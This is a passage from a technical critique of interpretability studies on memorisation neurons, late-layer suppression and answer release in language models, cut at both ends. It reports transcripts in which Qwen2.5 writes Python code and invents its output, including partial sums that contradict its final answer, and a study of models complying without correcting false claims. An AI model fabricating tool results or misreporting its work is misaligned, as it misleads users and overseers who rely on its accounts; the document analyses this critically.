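The change is also hard to tell from noise. Yan and colleagues counted 128 leakage questions in MATH-500 in a later experiment, so a change of 4.4 points would be five or six of those, plus a few from MinervaMath. A net gain of seven questions, for example, could mean that seven went from wrong to right and none went the other way. Chance would be an unlikely explanation for that, since seven coin flips all agree only 1.6% of the time. But the same net gain could also mean that 20 questions improved and 13 got worse, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 30% of the time by chance.

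The position of the most sensitive layer is also modest evidence for the theory. It agrees with the Anchor, but noise alone would put it in layers 18 to 20 about 11% of the time.

An appendix to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* has a heatmap of accuracy on leakage questions from the two benchmarks, for every layer and six scaling factors from 0 to 3. The scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which is what one would get from 40 questions per cell. For a score of 45%, the standard error is then

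$$\sqrt{\frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{40}} \approx 7.9 \text{ points}.$$

Nearly all the cells lie between 32.5% and 57.5%, or 13 to 23 right answers out of 40, which is within two standard errors of 45%. If every cell uses the same 40 questions, comparisons between cells are somewhat more precise than these standard errors imply. The changes of 3.8 and 4.4 points at layer 18 aren't multiples of 2.5 points, the value of one question in 40, so they must come from more questions or from an average over several cells.

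The heatmap doesn't fit the idea of an Anchor very well. One cell in layer 12, well before the proposed circuit, reaches 57.5%. In layer 19, which is part of the Anchor, scores stay between 40% and 45%, a difference of two questions, whether the neurons are turned off or amplified threefold.

The layer 25 results are also odd. Yan and colleagues write that scaling lowered accuracy there at every factor, and attribute this to the layer's role as an Adapter. In the heatmap, its scores run from 40% to 52.5%. These can all be declines only if the unscaled score is above 52.5%, but then nearly every cell in every other layer would be a decline as well. The main results may use different questions from the heatmap, but then the heatmap doesn't confirm them.

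Yan and colleagues find low scores when they switch off the chosen neurons in layer 22 (32.5%) and layer 23 (35%). The effect may be real, but it needn't involve a memorisation circuit, because Nepal and colleagues found that a related Qwen model depends heavily on layer 23 for maths, with or without reinforcement learning.

Most scores in the heatmap are near 45%, lower than both the original and the trained model scored on either benchmark in the weight-restoring experiments. Multiplying ten early neurons by 1.5 could hardly lower scores by 20 points or more in nearly every layer, so the questions, the prompt or the sampling settings must have been different. The heatmap has no column for α = 1, which would have given the right baseline.

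### A graded effect on question 42

On question 42, the inequality whose answer is 4, Yan and colleagues compared traces with the neurons suppressed (α = 0.2), unchanged (α = 1) and amplified (α = 3). Amplification made a formatting token the leading token at layer 22, one layer earlier than normal, and gave "4" a higher rank at layer 23 and a higher probability. Suppression delayed the formatting token's lead and lowered the probability of "4". They describe this control over the timing and strength of retrieval as evidence that the Anchor neurons are a "causally sufficient pathway for memory activation".

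The changes in the probability of "4" are about what one would expect from how the neurons were picked. The score favours neurons with "4" on their lists, so if those neurons have positive keys, turning them up will raise the logit for "4" and turning them down will lower it. This would happen even on a question the model had never seen.

The formatting token's earlier arrival is more interesting, because Yan and colleagues didn't select neurons for that token. It suggests that some of the neurons help the model prepare to write a final answer, whatever that answer is. Such neurons could raise accuracy without storing any answers. But they would also be active on fresh questions, so scaling them there should have had some consistent effect.

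At best, the experiment shows that these neurons can strengthen a signal that depends on many other components. The rest of the model was working normally in all three runs, so "sufficient" is too strong.

### Working question 213

Question 213 asks for

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{F_{n+1}}{F_n F_{n+2}}, \qquad F_0 = 0,\; F_1 = 1.$$

Because each term equals $1/F_n - 1/F_{n+2}$, the first *N* terms add up to

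$$S_N = 2 - \frac{1}{F_{N+1}} - \frac{1}{F_{N+2}}.$$

This approaches 2 as *N* grows, and it makes the partial sums that the model printed easy to check.

Yan and colleagues publish one transcript for each of three scaling factors. In all three, the model calculates the first few terms correctly, then writes Python code and makes up its output.

| | α = 0.2 | α = 1 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the code is meant to add | First 100 terms | First 4 terms | First 1, 2, 3, … 20 terms |
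| Output the model made up | 2.999999999999996 | 2 | 0.5, 1.167, 1.567, … 2.519 |
| Correct values | 2, to within rounding | 1.675 | 0.5, 1.167, 1.467, … 1.9999 |
| What the model infers about the infinite sum | It is 3 | It equals the printed output | It is 2 |

### The amplified run

With the retrieval neurons amplified threefold, the model lists 20 partial sums. The first two are right, but the third is too high by 0.1 and the errors grow from there. The made-up sums pass 2 at the sixth term and end at 2.519. Every term of the series is positive, so the partial sums can only rise, and by these numbers the infinite sum must be more than 2.5. But the model then writes that the partial sums approach 2 and gives 2 as its answer.

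(The code wouldn't have produced any numbers at all. It builds a list of Fibonacci numbers that is one entry too short, so Python would stop with an error on the first call.)

This part of the experiment looks most like a shortcut. The right answer contradicts the printed working, so something else made the model write "2". It could have been a memory of the problem, a general expectation that sums like this come out as small whole numbers, or the tripled neurons, which Yan and colleagues had picked partly for favouring "2".

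The digit 2 also appears throughout the text, including in the question's $F_{n+2}$ and the first term of the series, 1/2. Neurons that favour "2" might be active for that reason alone, and the selection would still pick them up. A question with an answer such as 47, and neither digit in the problem, would have been a much better test.

### The normal run wasn't far off

The unamplified run is harder to square with the claim. The model adds the first four terms in code and invents an output of 2. The correct total is

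$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{3} + \frac{3}{10} + \frac{5}{24} = \frac{67}{40} = 1.675.$$

The model then writes that the first few terms sum to 2 and that it is reasonable to conjecture that the infinite sum is also 2. Yan and colleagues still count this run as wrong.

If the model boxed 2 as its final answer, there was no failure for amplification to fix. If it boxed some other number, it did so right after writing the correct answer twice. Either way, the unamplified model produced "2" as its estimate of the sum, so it is hard to call the answer "inaccessible" to it. Yan and colleagues also report that token probabilities stayed low throughout this run. That would be surprising at the final answer of a solution that had just arrived at 2, so the transcript and the trace may come from different samples.

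The invented output may itself be a sign of memorisation. The model had four fractions that add up to 1.675 but printed exactly 2, perhaps because it remembered the answer and made up an output to match. This explanation is plausible and would support the contamination account, but it would also mean that the model was already recalling the answer at α = 1, so amplification didn't enable the recall.

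Chance could also produce the published pattern, in which the runs at α = 0.2 and 1 are wrong and the run at α = 3 is right. Suppose scaling has no effect and the model solves a question with probability *p* on each attempt. The chance of this pattern is

$$p\,(1-p)^2,$$

which is highest at *p* = 1/3, where it is 4/27, or about 15%. Among 128 leakage questions, up to 19 could show it with no effect at all. Yan and colleagues present question 213 as an example of cases in which normal retrieval fails completely, but it is the only such case they show. Twenty samples at each scaling factor would have told us much more than one.

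### Could amplification have put the answer there?

The strongest reason to doubt the interpretation is that the neuron score uses the correct answer. Suppose a model has not computed the sum in question 213 and is leaning towards 3. If researchers look up the answer, find active neurons that favour "2", and triple their activations, the model may well output 2. They could perhaps have made it output 5, a wrong answer, by amplifying neurons that favour "5" instead.

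Nothing in the published experiment rules this out, but it would be easy to test. Researchers could repeat the selection with "5" as the supposed answer and see how often amplification produces a 5. If amplification produced wrong answers as readily as right ones, it would be inserting answers. If it produced only the right answer, that would be good evidence that the model already held that answer.

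The objection has limits. If tripling a neuron adds much to the logit for "2", the neuron was already raising that logit a little. And if only one or two of the ten neurons have the answer on their lists, the direct effect on the logit may be too small to matter.

Yan and colleagues could use their own trace to give a better reply. In the amplified run, some other token has a high probability from the middle layers onwards, and "2" appears abruptly at layers 26 and 27, the last two. They don't say which layer they scaled for this question, but it was probably one of layers 18 to 20, because their discussion of question 42 refers to Functional Anchor neurons. If the tripled neurons had simply written "2" at layer 18, the lens should show "2" from that layer on, unless a later layer cancelled it. It doesn't, so the neurons seem to have triggered something that later layers turned into an answer.

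This reply is unconvincing because the lens can't detect a small push. In the made-up example from the start of the report, tripling the neurons added 1.6 to the logit for "2", which multiplies the odds of "2" by about 5. At a layer where another token has nearly all the probability and "2" has 0.01%, the push raises "2" to 0.05%, and both values look like zero on a plot from 0 to 100%. At the output, where "2" has a logit of 5 and its competitor "3" has a logit of 6, the same push raises "2" from 27% to 65%. So the neurons could have written "2" directly at layer 18, and the trace would still seem to show it appearing only at the end.

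A late rise in probability is ambiguous when one token dominates the middle layers. Answers also normally emerge late in Llama and OLMo, where Yan and colleagues see no shortcut.

The position of the trace is a more basic problem. In the amplified run, the model writes that the partial sums approach 2 and that the sum converges to 2 before it gives the final answer. If the trace comes from the final answer, it may only show the model copying that digit. The informative position is just before the words "approach 2", where the preceding text ended in 2.519 and the model had to choose a number.

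Researchers could separate the two accounts by holding the text fixed and measuring two effects of the scaling. To isolate the direct effect, they would run the model normally and add the neurons' extra contribution, Δ, to the stream only after the last layer. To isolate the response of the later layers, they would run the model with the neurons amplified and subtract Δ after the last layer. If the direct effect is enough to put "2" first, the neurons supplied the answer. If the later layers' response puts it first instead, the neurons triggered a computation elsewhere, as the phrase "latent shortcut pathway" suggests.

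Researchers can draw firmer conclusions when they know what a model has memorised. In *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Fu and colleagues designed tasks to separate memorisation from generalisation. They found distinct sets of neurons for each, both in a GPT-2 model they trained from scratch and in a Llama 3.2 model they trained further. They could steer the models towards either one by intervening on these neurons while the models ran. This makes it more plausible that a few neurons could do something similar in Qwen, but it doesn't show that the ten neurons behind question 213 are of this kind.

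### Which model was amplified?

The term "base model" is ambiguous in the claim that the pathway is "inaccessible to the base model". In the weight-restoring experiments, Yan and colleagues use it for Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training on spurious rewards. In the discussion of question 213, it could also mean the run without amplification, whichever model was used.

The result means quite different things depending on whether the original or the trained model was amplified. If it was the original model, tripling a few neurons did roughly what spurious training does, which would support the paper's wider account. If it was the trained model, the answer was still inaccessible after training, and amplification achieved more than training had.

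The original model seems more likely. Yan and colleagues introduce their case studies as leakage samples, so we would expect the original model to answer them wrongly at α = 1. The low scores in the heatmap also suggest the original model, since 45% is much closer to its results than to the trained model's. But the section introduces the method as a way to suppress memorisation, which would make more sense for the trained model, and the transcripts are labelled only "Qwen2.5".

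On this reading, the claim is that the original model couldn't reach the answer to question 213 by itself. The model scored 78% on the MATH-500 leakage questions, so this is doubtful for a typical question in that group, and the transcript makes it doubtful for question 213 as well.

### Suppression without the answer key

Yan and colleagues also describe an intervention that avoids the circularity because it doesn't use the correct answer to choose neurons. They use this "probe-gated audit" to find out which of the trained model's successes depend on the shortcut.

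The audit first uses a probe at layer 19 to score each prompt for signs of leakage. It intervenes only if the score is higher than 99% of the scores for a set of control prompts. In that case, it halves the activations (α = 0.5) of the 50 neurons that the probe ranks highest in that layer while the model answers. If a right answer becomes wrong under this suppression, the audit counts it as dependent on the shortcut.

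| Questions | Gate opened | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 leakage questions | 79 of 128 | 100% | 85.16% |
| AIME 2025 | 0 of 30 | 30% | 30% |
| LiveMathBench | 0 of 100 | 21% | 21% |
| OlymMATH (easy, English) | 0 of 100 | 7% | 7% |
| OmniMATH (100 questions) | 3 of 100 | 36% | 35% |

The model lost 19 of its 128 successes on MATH-500. Yan and colleagues report a p-value of 3.81 × 10⁻⁶ from McNemar's test, which compares how many questions switched from right to wrong with how many switched from wrong to right. The figure is exactly what one gets from 19 switches in the same direction:

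$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{19} \approx 3.81 \times 10^{-6}.$$

But the group contains only questions the trained model had answered correctly, so no question could switch from wrong to right. Any 19 losses would have given this p-value, whatever caused them. A better comparison is how many answers the model would lose if it tried again. In the weight-restoring experiments, the unmodified trained model got 98% of the MATH-500 leakage questions right, so a second attempt should lose two or three out of 128. Nineteen is clearly more, so suppression probably did have an effect.

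It is less clear whether halving the neurons had this effect by blocking recall. Halving 50 neurons could also disturb ordinary calculation, and the model may only just get the leakage questions right. Halving 50 other neurons with similar activations on the same 79 questions would show how many correct answers the model loses from a general disturbance.

The unchanged scores on newer benchmarks can't fill this gap, because the gate never opened on AIME 2025, LiveMathBench or OlymMATH. The model ran without any intervention, so its scores had to stay the same. The lay summary of *Spurious Rewards Paradox* on the ICML website states that when the researchers weaken the shortcut, "performance on fresh questions is mostly unchanged". In the audit, they weakened it on only three fresh questions, all from OmniMATH, and the model's score there fell by one. Only the earlier scaling experiment changed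 neurons across a whole leakage-free dataset, and it used a different method to choose them.

The newer benchmarks do test the gate. It opened on 3 of 330 fresh questions (0.9%), about what a threshold at the 99th percentile should produce, compared with 62% of the leakage questions. So the probe detects something that most of the MATH-500 questions have and the newer questions lack. This could be contamination, but it could also be question style or difficulty, since the model scored no higher than 36% on any of the newer benchmarks. The 62% rate would also be inflated if the probe had been trained on the same 128 questions. A natural control would be newly written problems that match MATH-500 in style and difficulty, which should rarely open the gate if the probe detects contamination.

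The audit classifies 15% of the trained model's new successes on MATH-500 as dependent on the shortcut. Of the 79 questions that the probe flagged, the model still got 60 right with the neurons at half strength. The true share could be higher, because halving their strength may not be enough to block recall and other layers may carry part of the signal. Finding out how many of the remaining successes depend on memory would require stronger suppression with matched controls.

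## Do the last layers of other models override a correct answer?

Language models can lose a correct answer in their last layers. In the best-supported case, the prompt is full of false examples, the middle layers classify new inputs more accurately than the final output does, and deleting the late layers recovers part of the lost accuracy. Researchers have since made a similar claim about counting letters, but with much weaker evidence.

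In an override, the right answer ranks first until late layers move another answer above it. This differs from the failed run on question 42, where late MLP blocks still promoted the right answer.

### False examples in the prompt

Halawi and colleagues gave models classification tasks with up to 40 worked examples in the prompt. In one version, every example had a wrong label, and inputs of the same class always got the same wrong label. In a toy task, the prompt might label tomato, garlic and kale as "sport" and then ask the model to label beet.

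They tested 11 models on 14 datasets, covering tasks such as sentiment analysis, hate speech detection and topic classification. With GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, they also switched off parts of every layer after layer 16:

| Parts switched off after layer 16 | Accuracy with false examples | Accuracy with correct examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| MLP blocks | 38.0% | 65.8% |
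| Attention heads | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Both | 47.7% | 64.0% |

Switching off the late layers recovered 10 of the 28 points lost when the examples were false, and lowered the score by only 1.5 points when they were correct. Nearly all of the recovery came from switching off the attention heads. This makes sense because the false labels are elsewhere in the prompt, and the model can only retrieve them through attention.

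Halawi and colleagues then looked for the heads responsible. They scored each head by how strongly it attended to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new input, and picked the top five using only the toy task. Setting these heads to zero narrowed the gap between false and correct examples by an average of 38.9% across the 14 real datasets. Removing five random heads had very little effect. This is better evidence than any lens trace because removing specific parts of the model restored correct answers.

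The effect has limits, though. When only half the examples had wrong labels, removing the five heads narrowed the gap by about 15%. Switching off late layers helped other models less. GPT2-XL improved from 42.0% to 44.6%, and GPT-NeoX from 45.2% to 46.1%, which is within the margin of error. Without its late layers, GPT-J still did 16 points worse with false examples than with correct ones, so most of the gap arises in earlier layers.

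It's also debatable whether the late layers made a mistake. After 40 examples in which vegetables are "sport", answering "sport" for beet sensibly continues the pattern. Halawi and colleagues argue that the setting resembles realistic failures, such as when a programmer uses the wrong method name throughout a prompt. The comparison seems fair, but a model that ignored its examples would be much less useful in general.

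### Later evidence on late layers

Halawi and colleagues call the pattern overthinking, and note that Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens to find it in other models. But overthinking doesn't seem to explain most wrong answers to ordinary factual questions.

In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) tested four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on 2,256 such questions, including "What country is Aníbal Ponce a citizen of?" For each possible answer, Rana averaged the residual streams from the questions where the model gave that answer. At one layer, between 47% and 71% of the way through the network, the model's answer suddenly became much easier to predict from the stream.

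Some wrong answers were near misses, where the model picked the right option when it was given the same question as multiple choice. In these cases, the right answer's average stream was already among the closest to the question's stream at that layer. Its median rank was 1 or 2, compared with 4 to 8 when the wrong answer was not a near miss.

The final output separated near misses from other errors about as well as the rank at the earlier layer did, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.82 compared with 0.75 to 0.82. If the later layers had been erasing right answers, the final output should have separated them clearly less well. The right answer was a close second partway through the network and usually remained so at the output.

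(The smallest model is a poor test of this. A near miss required the right option in at least three of four orderings, which random guessing would achieve about 5% of the time, and only 6% of that model's wrong answers qualified.)

Late layers can also correct a wrong answer. Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, tested 17 models on 278 pairs of prompts, with each pair differing only in a detail that reversed the correct answer, such as a negation. In many of the models, the middle layers leaned towards the wrong answer and the late layers corrected it.

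Deng tested this by removing what the last 15% of layers add to the residual stream. On the negation questions, this reduced the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model only from 98% to 95%. But 11.0% of answers flipped in the third of questions with the strongest early lean towards the wrong answer, compared with none in the third with the weakest lean. On questions about who did what to whom, the figures were 29.3% and 3.4%.

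So a disagreement between middle and late layers doesn't show which is right, and studying only wrong outputs would miss all the corrections. Deng also found that the logit lens exaggerated the early lean in Llama. The lean measured 0.72 with the lens but 0.023 with a causal method, which copied the middle-layer state into a neutral prompt and checked which answer resulted.

*Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) describes a failure in earlier layers, in which models carry out a routine request without correcting a false claim in it. According to the paper, the output already leans towards compliance in the middle layers. Attention to the false claim increases again in layers 19 to 27, but this doesn't change the outcome. If that is right, the last layers fail to restore the correction, but they aren't what suppresses it.

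The evidence that these models detect the error is less convincing. The paper cites similar uncertainty and nearly identical internal states (cosine similarity above 0.99) whether or not the model corrects the claim. But as Rana notes, a few dimensions of the residual stream have much larger values than the rest and can dominate the cosine similarity.

### Counting letters

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that models often compute the right number of letters in a word and that their last layers then suppress it.

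The test had 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", where the answer is 3. The prompts were balanced between answers of 1, 2 and 3, and models had to complete each one in a single forward pass. The models came from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families and had 2 to 9 billion parameters.

Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma models almost always answered "1", while Llama models spread their answers almost evenly regardless of the word. Instruction-tuned versions did little better, at around 40%, and most of them alternated between "1" and "2".

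Datta and colleagues then trained linear probes to read the count from the residual stream. They used a separate probe for each letter and tested it on words it hadn't seen. For Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy depended on the position:

| Position | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individual tokens within the word | Above 90% in early layers |
| Last token of the word | Reliably above 80% |
| Last token of the prompt, where the model answers | Consistently below 80% |

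They add that the count is decodable whether or not the model answers correctly. Arithmetic supports this. If a probe is right on 80% of questions and the model on 33%, the probe is right and the model wrong on at least 47% of all questions. The model gets 67% of questions wrong, so the probe is right on at least 70% of the model's errors.

But the probes and the model were tested on different questions. The probes' data included words with none of the target letter, and the number of possible counts varied by letter. A probe for a rare letter might have only two or three possible counts to choose from, so chance accuracy could be well above 33%.

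The larger issue is whether the model has counted anything. If it splits "strawberry" into "straw" and "berry", attention can bring information about "straw" into the stream at "berry". A probe there could learn from other words that "straw" has one "r" and "berry" has two, and add them up itself. Datta and colleagues argue that their probes can't have memorised the answers, since no word appears in both training and test data. But different words can share tokens, so this doesn't rule out that the probes at the end of a word learned the counts for individual tokens.

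Asking about one letter and probing for another would help distinguish an answer from the word's spelling. If the number of "r"s is just as decodable when the prompt asks about "b", the stream contains the spelling but not necessarily an answer to the question. The high accuracy on single tokens in early layers suggests that much of what the probes detect is spelling.

### Does the gap measure suppression?

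To find where the right count gets lost, Datta and colleagues used the logit lens and tracked a probability gap:

$$\Delta_p = P(\text{model's output}) - P(\text{right answer}).$$

They averaged the gap over about 100 prompts that the model got wrong. An increase from one point in the network to the next counts as suppression. In Qwen2.5-3B, the gap grew by about 4 percentage points at the MLP block of the second-to-last layer, 9 at the attention heads of the last layer and 8 at the last MLP block. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, the last MLP block accounted for nearly all of the increase, about 7.5 points.

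The model outputs its most probable token, so whenever it answers wrongly, the wrong token has a higher probability than the right one and the gap ends up positive. Early in the network, the lens usually gives both tokens almost no probability, so the gap starts near zero. It therefore has to grow in between, and it will tend to grow where the model starts giving probability to digits, even if the correct answer is never suppressed.

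In this made-up example, the right answer is "2" and the model outputs "1":

| | Before the last layer | After the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "1" | 2% | 40% |
| Probability of "2" | 1.5% | 30% |
| Gap | 0.5 points | 10 points |
| Lead of "1" in logits | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The last layer has made the right answer twenty times more likely without changing its probability relative to "1". But by the gap measure, the layer has suppressed the right answer by 9.5 points.

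Something like this may have happened in Qwen. Datta and colleagues also report that the last layer raised the probability of the model's default answer by about 30%. If that means percentage points on the same prompts, then

$$\text{change in } P(\text{right answer}) \approx 30 - (9 + 8) = +13 \text{ points},$$

so the last layer made the right count more likely, though it helped "1" even more. For LLaMA, the same calculation gives a decline of less than one point. The averages may not be strictly comparable, but they give little reason to think that the right count loses much probability in either model.

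In their patching experiments, Datta and colleagues used a better measure, the right count's logit minus the average logit of the other two counts. This difference doesn't change when the logits of all the digits rise by the same amount. Plotting it layer by layer for the wrong outputs would show whether the right count's logit falls relative to the other two.

Measuring only wrong outputs creates another problem, especially for LLaMA. Suppose its last MLP block nudges the three counts up or down at random, regardless of the word. The model tends to answer wrongly when the nudge favours a wrong count, so those prompts tend to enter the average, while prompts where it favours the right count tend to drop out. The average would then show the block working against the right answer, even though its effect doesn't depend on which count is right. Repeating the measurement on the model's correct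 answers would reveal this bias, because the same block should then appear to favour the right count.

When the right answer is 2 and Qwen says 1, the remaining wrong count, 3, is a natural comparison. If the last layers widen the gap between "1" and "3" as much as the gap between "1" and "2", they simply favour "1" regardless of the right answer. This bias towards "1" would help on the third of questions where the answer is 1. Datta and colleagues similarly write that the late layers amplify a default strategy, which is a weaker claim than saying that they suppress a count the model has worked out.

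### What patching and deletion could add

Datta and colleagues' patching results don't settle the question either. The researchers ran a prompt normally, changed its word or letter for a second run, and copied activations from the first run into the second. They kept only pairs in which the model favoured the right answer in the first run, so these experiments don't examine what goes wrong when the model miscounts.

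One attention head in Qwen2.5-3B, which the researchers place in the final layer, had a restoration score of about −10% to −15%, meaning that copying its activations from the first run made the model favour the right count less. They count this as support for late suppression. Since the model favoured the right count in the first run, the head may only have made the model less confident.

They didn't run the most direct test, which is to remove suspected components from a failing run and see whether the right count returns. Halawi and colleagues ran this kind of test on their five heads.

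There are two useful ways to ablate the last MLP block. Setting its output to zero would remove everything it writes, including any constant preference for "1". Replacing the output with its average over many prompts would keep that preference and remove only what depends on the particular word. If the right count came back only with the first method, a fixed default had been outweighing it. If it also came back with the second, the block had probably been responding to the right count by suppressing it.

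Their probes point to another possible cause. The count is easier to read at the word than at the position where the model answers, and no single attention head seems to move it from one to the other. Patching had only weak effects, mostly below 5%, scattered over many layers. Perhaps only part of the information reaches the end of the prompt, or it arrives in a form that the output layer can't read. Either way, the right count might never have ranked first at any layer, in which case the last layers had no correct answer to override.

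Datta and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't give a complete causal account. They saw the same patterns in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, but repeating the measurement on larger models doesn't clarify what it measures.

### Heads that lower the right answer for good reason

Training can produce a component that pushes against right answers. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) studied one in detail and found that it makes the model better at predicting text.

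The component is the attention head L10H7 in GPT-2 Small. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love", because the word has just appeared. L10H7 detects this prediction, attends back to "love" in the prompt and lowers its logit. This makes the model more likely to output the correct word, "war".

When McDougall and colleagues replaced the head's output with its average on ordinary web text, the model's predictions got worse. They also built a version of the head that could only do copy suppression, and it preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

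But on some tasks the copied word is correct. When GPT-2 Small completes the sentence about Mary and John, earlier heads copy "Mary" from the prompt, and L10H7 lowers the score of "Mary", but not enough to change the output. Researchers who studied only such sentences would find a late head that consistently lowers the score of the right answer. Earlier researchers did find such heads but could not explain them.

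This is a problem for any claim about suppression that rests on one narrow task. L10H7 responds to overconfident copying in general and lowers the logits of both right and wrong words. The late components in the letter-counting study may have a similarly general role, but they probably don't do exactly the same thing, because copy suppression requires the word to appear in the prompt, and the right count usually doesn't.

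Copy suppression also complicates deletion experiments. If researchers remove the heads that copy "Mary", L10H7 has less copying to suppress, so its effect on the answer changes. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the model's compensation for such a deletion to L10H7 and one similar head. They also found copy suppression in larger models, including the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of Llama 2, but the heads responsible were weaker.

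A model without this kind of suppression can do worse than guessing. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a point in training where accuracy on a task with repeated names drops below chance. Replacing selected heads at that point improved performance, which supports the paper's explanation that those heads were copying the wrong name. Mature suppression seems to develop later.

### When the user asks for suppression

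A model should hold back the right answer when the user asks it to. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions with obvious one-word answers, such as what the capital of France is, and told it not to use the answer word.

The model often used the word anyway. It broke the instruction in 5% of samples when it had less than a 20% chance of giving the word without the instruction, and in 44% when that chance was at least 80%.

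For this last group, Rana compared prompts on which the model's top-ranked answer obeyed the instruction with prompts on which it didn't. The two sets were almost identical without the instruction. With it, they separated in layers 22 to 27, the last six:

| Measure for the forbidden word | Model obeyed | Model disobeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Final probability without the instruction | 93% | 94% |
| Final probability with the instruction | 22% | 86% |
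| Push from the last MLP block, with the instruction | +9.7 logits | +12.4 logits |
| Push from the last attention block, with the instruction | −1.2 logits | −0.8 logits |

When the model obeyed, the forbidden word's probability rose until about layer 25 and then fell. On a lens trace this looks just like an override. The right answer to the question leads, or nearly does, until the last layers replace it. Here the user asked for that replacement, and the model fails when it doesn't happen.

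The last layer still raised the forbidden word's logit by about 8.5 when the model obeyed. The model presumably avoided the word because the layer raised other words' logits more. So even real and useful suppression can consist largely of promoting alternatives, and researchers need to compare several tokens to detect it.

To check that these layers matter, Rana also ran a patching experiment on 250 prompts, copying the residual stream at the answer position from a run without the instruction into a run with it. Where the model had obeyed the instruction, patching after layer 25 or earlier raised the forbidden word's probability by at most 7 points. Patching after layer 26 raised it by 24 points, and after layer 27 by 38. The last figure must match the full effect of the instruction, because no layers remain to change the result. The small effect at layer 25 is more informative because it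 suggests that the last two layers can still read the instruction elsewhere in the prompt and suppress the word again.

When the model had not followed the instruction, the same patch lowered the word's probability by up to 15 points. On those prompts, the instruction had made the word more likely on average, perhaps because it mentions the word.

Rana found that the model attends more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so this difference in attention can't be what makes it fail.

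## Can an answer that is encoded but not passed on be released?

Researchers have sometimes made a model give an answer that it contained but wasn't using. The most convincing success came from removing a specific obstacle inside the model. Other attempts failed or worked only by using the correct answers.

In most of these cases, the right answer never becomes the top candidate at the output, so late suppression isn't the problem. The information stays at an earlier position in the text, arrives after the layers that could have used it, or arrives in a form that the last layers can't turn into the right token.

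An intervention releases an answer if it makes the model output the answer without itself supplying the answer. Amplifying the neurons behind question 213 may not meet this standard, because Yan and colleagues chose those neurons partly by looking up the answer.

### Two-step questions

Completing "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" takes two facts, that John Lennon performed the song and that Yoko Ono was his spouse. A model can answer a question about each fact correctly and still get the combined question wrong. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied such failures in six Llama and Pythia models with about 7 to 70 billion parameters. They kept only questions where the model had answered each step correctly when asked separately, which left 202 to 595 failures per model.

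To check which answers the models had computed, the researchers copied the residual stream from one position into a separate prompt that gets the model to describe an entity. Copying from the last token of the entity named in the original prompt ("Imagine" in the example) recovered the intermediate answer ("John Lennon") in 41% to 78% of the failures. Copying from the end of the prompt recovered the final answer in 33% to 65%. These figures come from a lenient test, which counted a state as containing a name if any of many attempts produced it.

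Biran and colleagues think the first step often finishes too late. The model finds the intermediate answer, "John Lennon", in its early layers, then has to look up his spouse in later layers, which may not store that fact. If they are right, the intermediate answer should appear later in failures than in successes. It did in four of the six models. In Llama 3 8B, for example, the average was layer 11.9 in failures and 8.9 in successes. In the other two models, it appeared slightly earlier in failures.

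They tested the idea with back-patching, which gives a late state another pass through earlier layers. In a model with 32 layers, for example, they might

1. run the question and save the residual stream at one position after layer 20,
2. run the same question again and put the saved state in place of the one after layer 10, and
3. let the model continue from there, so that layers 11 to 20 process the state a second time.

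At the last token of "Imagine", some pair of layers fixed 32% to 66% of failures, depending on the model. At the end of the prompt, the range was 36% to 62%.

These percentages count a question as fixed if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model has 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairs. If each patch had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by accident, about 39% of questions would be counted as fixed.

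$$1 - 0.999^{496} \approx 39\%$$

of the failures. The real rate of accidents is probably lower. Neighbouring pairs do similar things, so 496 patches aren't 496 independent attempts, and a random disturbance will rarely produce "Yoko Ono" in particular. But a disturbed model could easily name some other famous person connected to the question, and occasionally that would be the right one.

A matched control would run the same search with states from unrelated questions, or count how often some pair of layers produces a particular wrong name, such as another musician's wife. A simpler check would be to choose one pair using half the questions and test it on the rest. Biran and colleagues leave the choice of layers to future work and say that back-patching isn't yet a practical way to answer questions. They also report that back-patching kept 100% of the originally correct answers, but this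 figure uses the same rule, so it doesn't show that a typical patch is harmless.

In Llama 2 13B, patches at the end of the prompt worked best when they moved a state from the upper layers to the lower ones. This gives the explanation some support, since it predicts that pattern. The pattern isn't decisive, because inserting a state earlier also leaves more layers in which any disturbance could change the answer.

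If back-patching works as intended, it usually releases the intermediate answer, and the model then uses the extra layers to look up the rest. Writing out "John Lennon" does the same thing more thoroughly, because the name enters the network again at the first layer. Biran and colleagues expect step-by-step prompting to be far more effective for anyone who just wants better answers.

### Multiple choice

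The best evidence of a successful release comes from an experiment in which the model's refusal mechanism interfered with its answers. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports the experiment, which the company asks readers to treat as preliminary. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-option questions, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the user first announced a harmful purpose.

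Anthropic's researchers traced this with features, which are directions in a model's activations that seem to stand for recognisable concepts. One feature normally marks the correct option. It was weaker after the harmful statement, but in 93% of questions it was still stronger on the correct option than on the wrong one, so the model could apparently still tell them apart.

Certain attention heads normally fetch the letter of the correct option. Here, their attention became muddled and often favoured the wrong option, so the right letter often never reached the late layers. If a late layer had been flipping the answer, these heads would have kept attending to the right option, so a late flip can't be the main explanation.

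An attention head scores each earlier position by multiplying a query vector from the current position with a key vector from the earlier one. (These keys are unrelated to the neuron activations that Yan and colleagues call keys.) If each vector is a sum of features, the score splits into parts:

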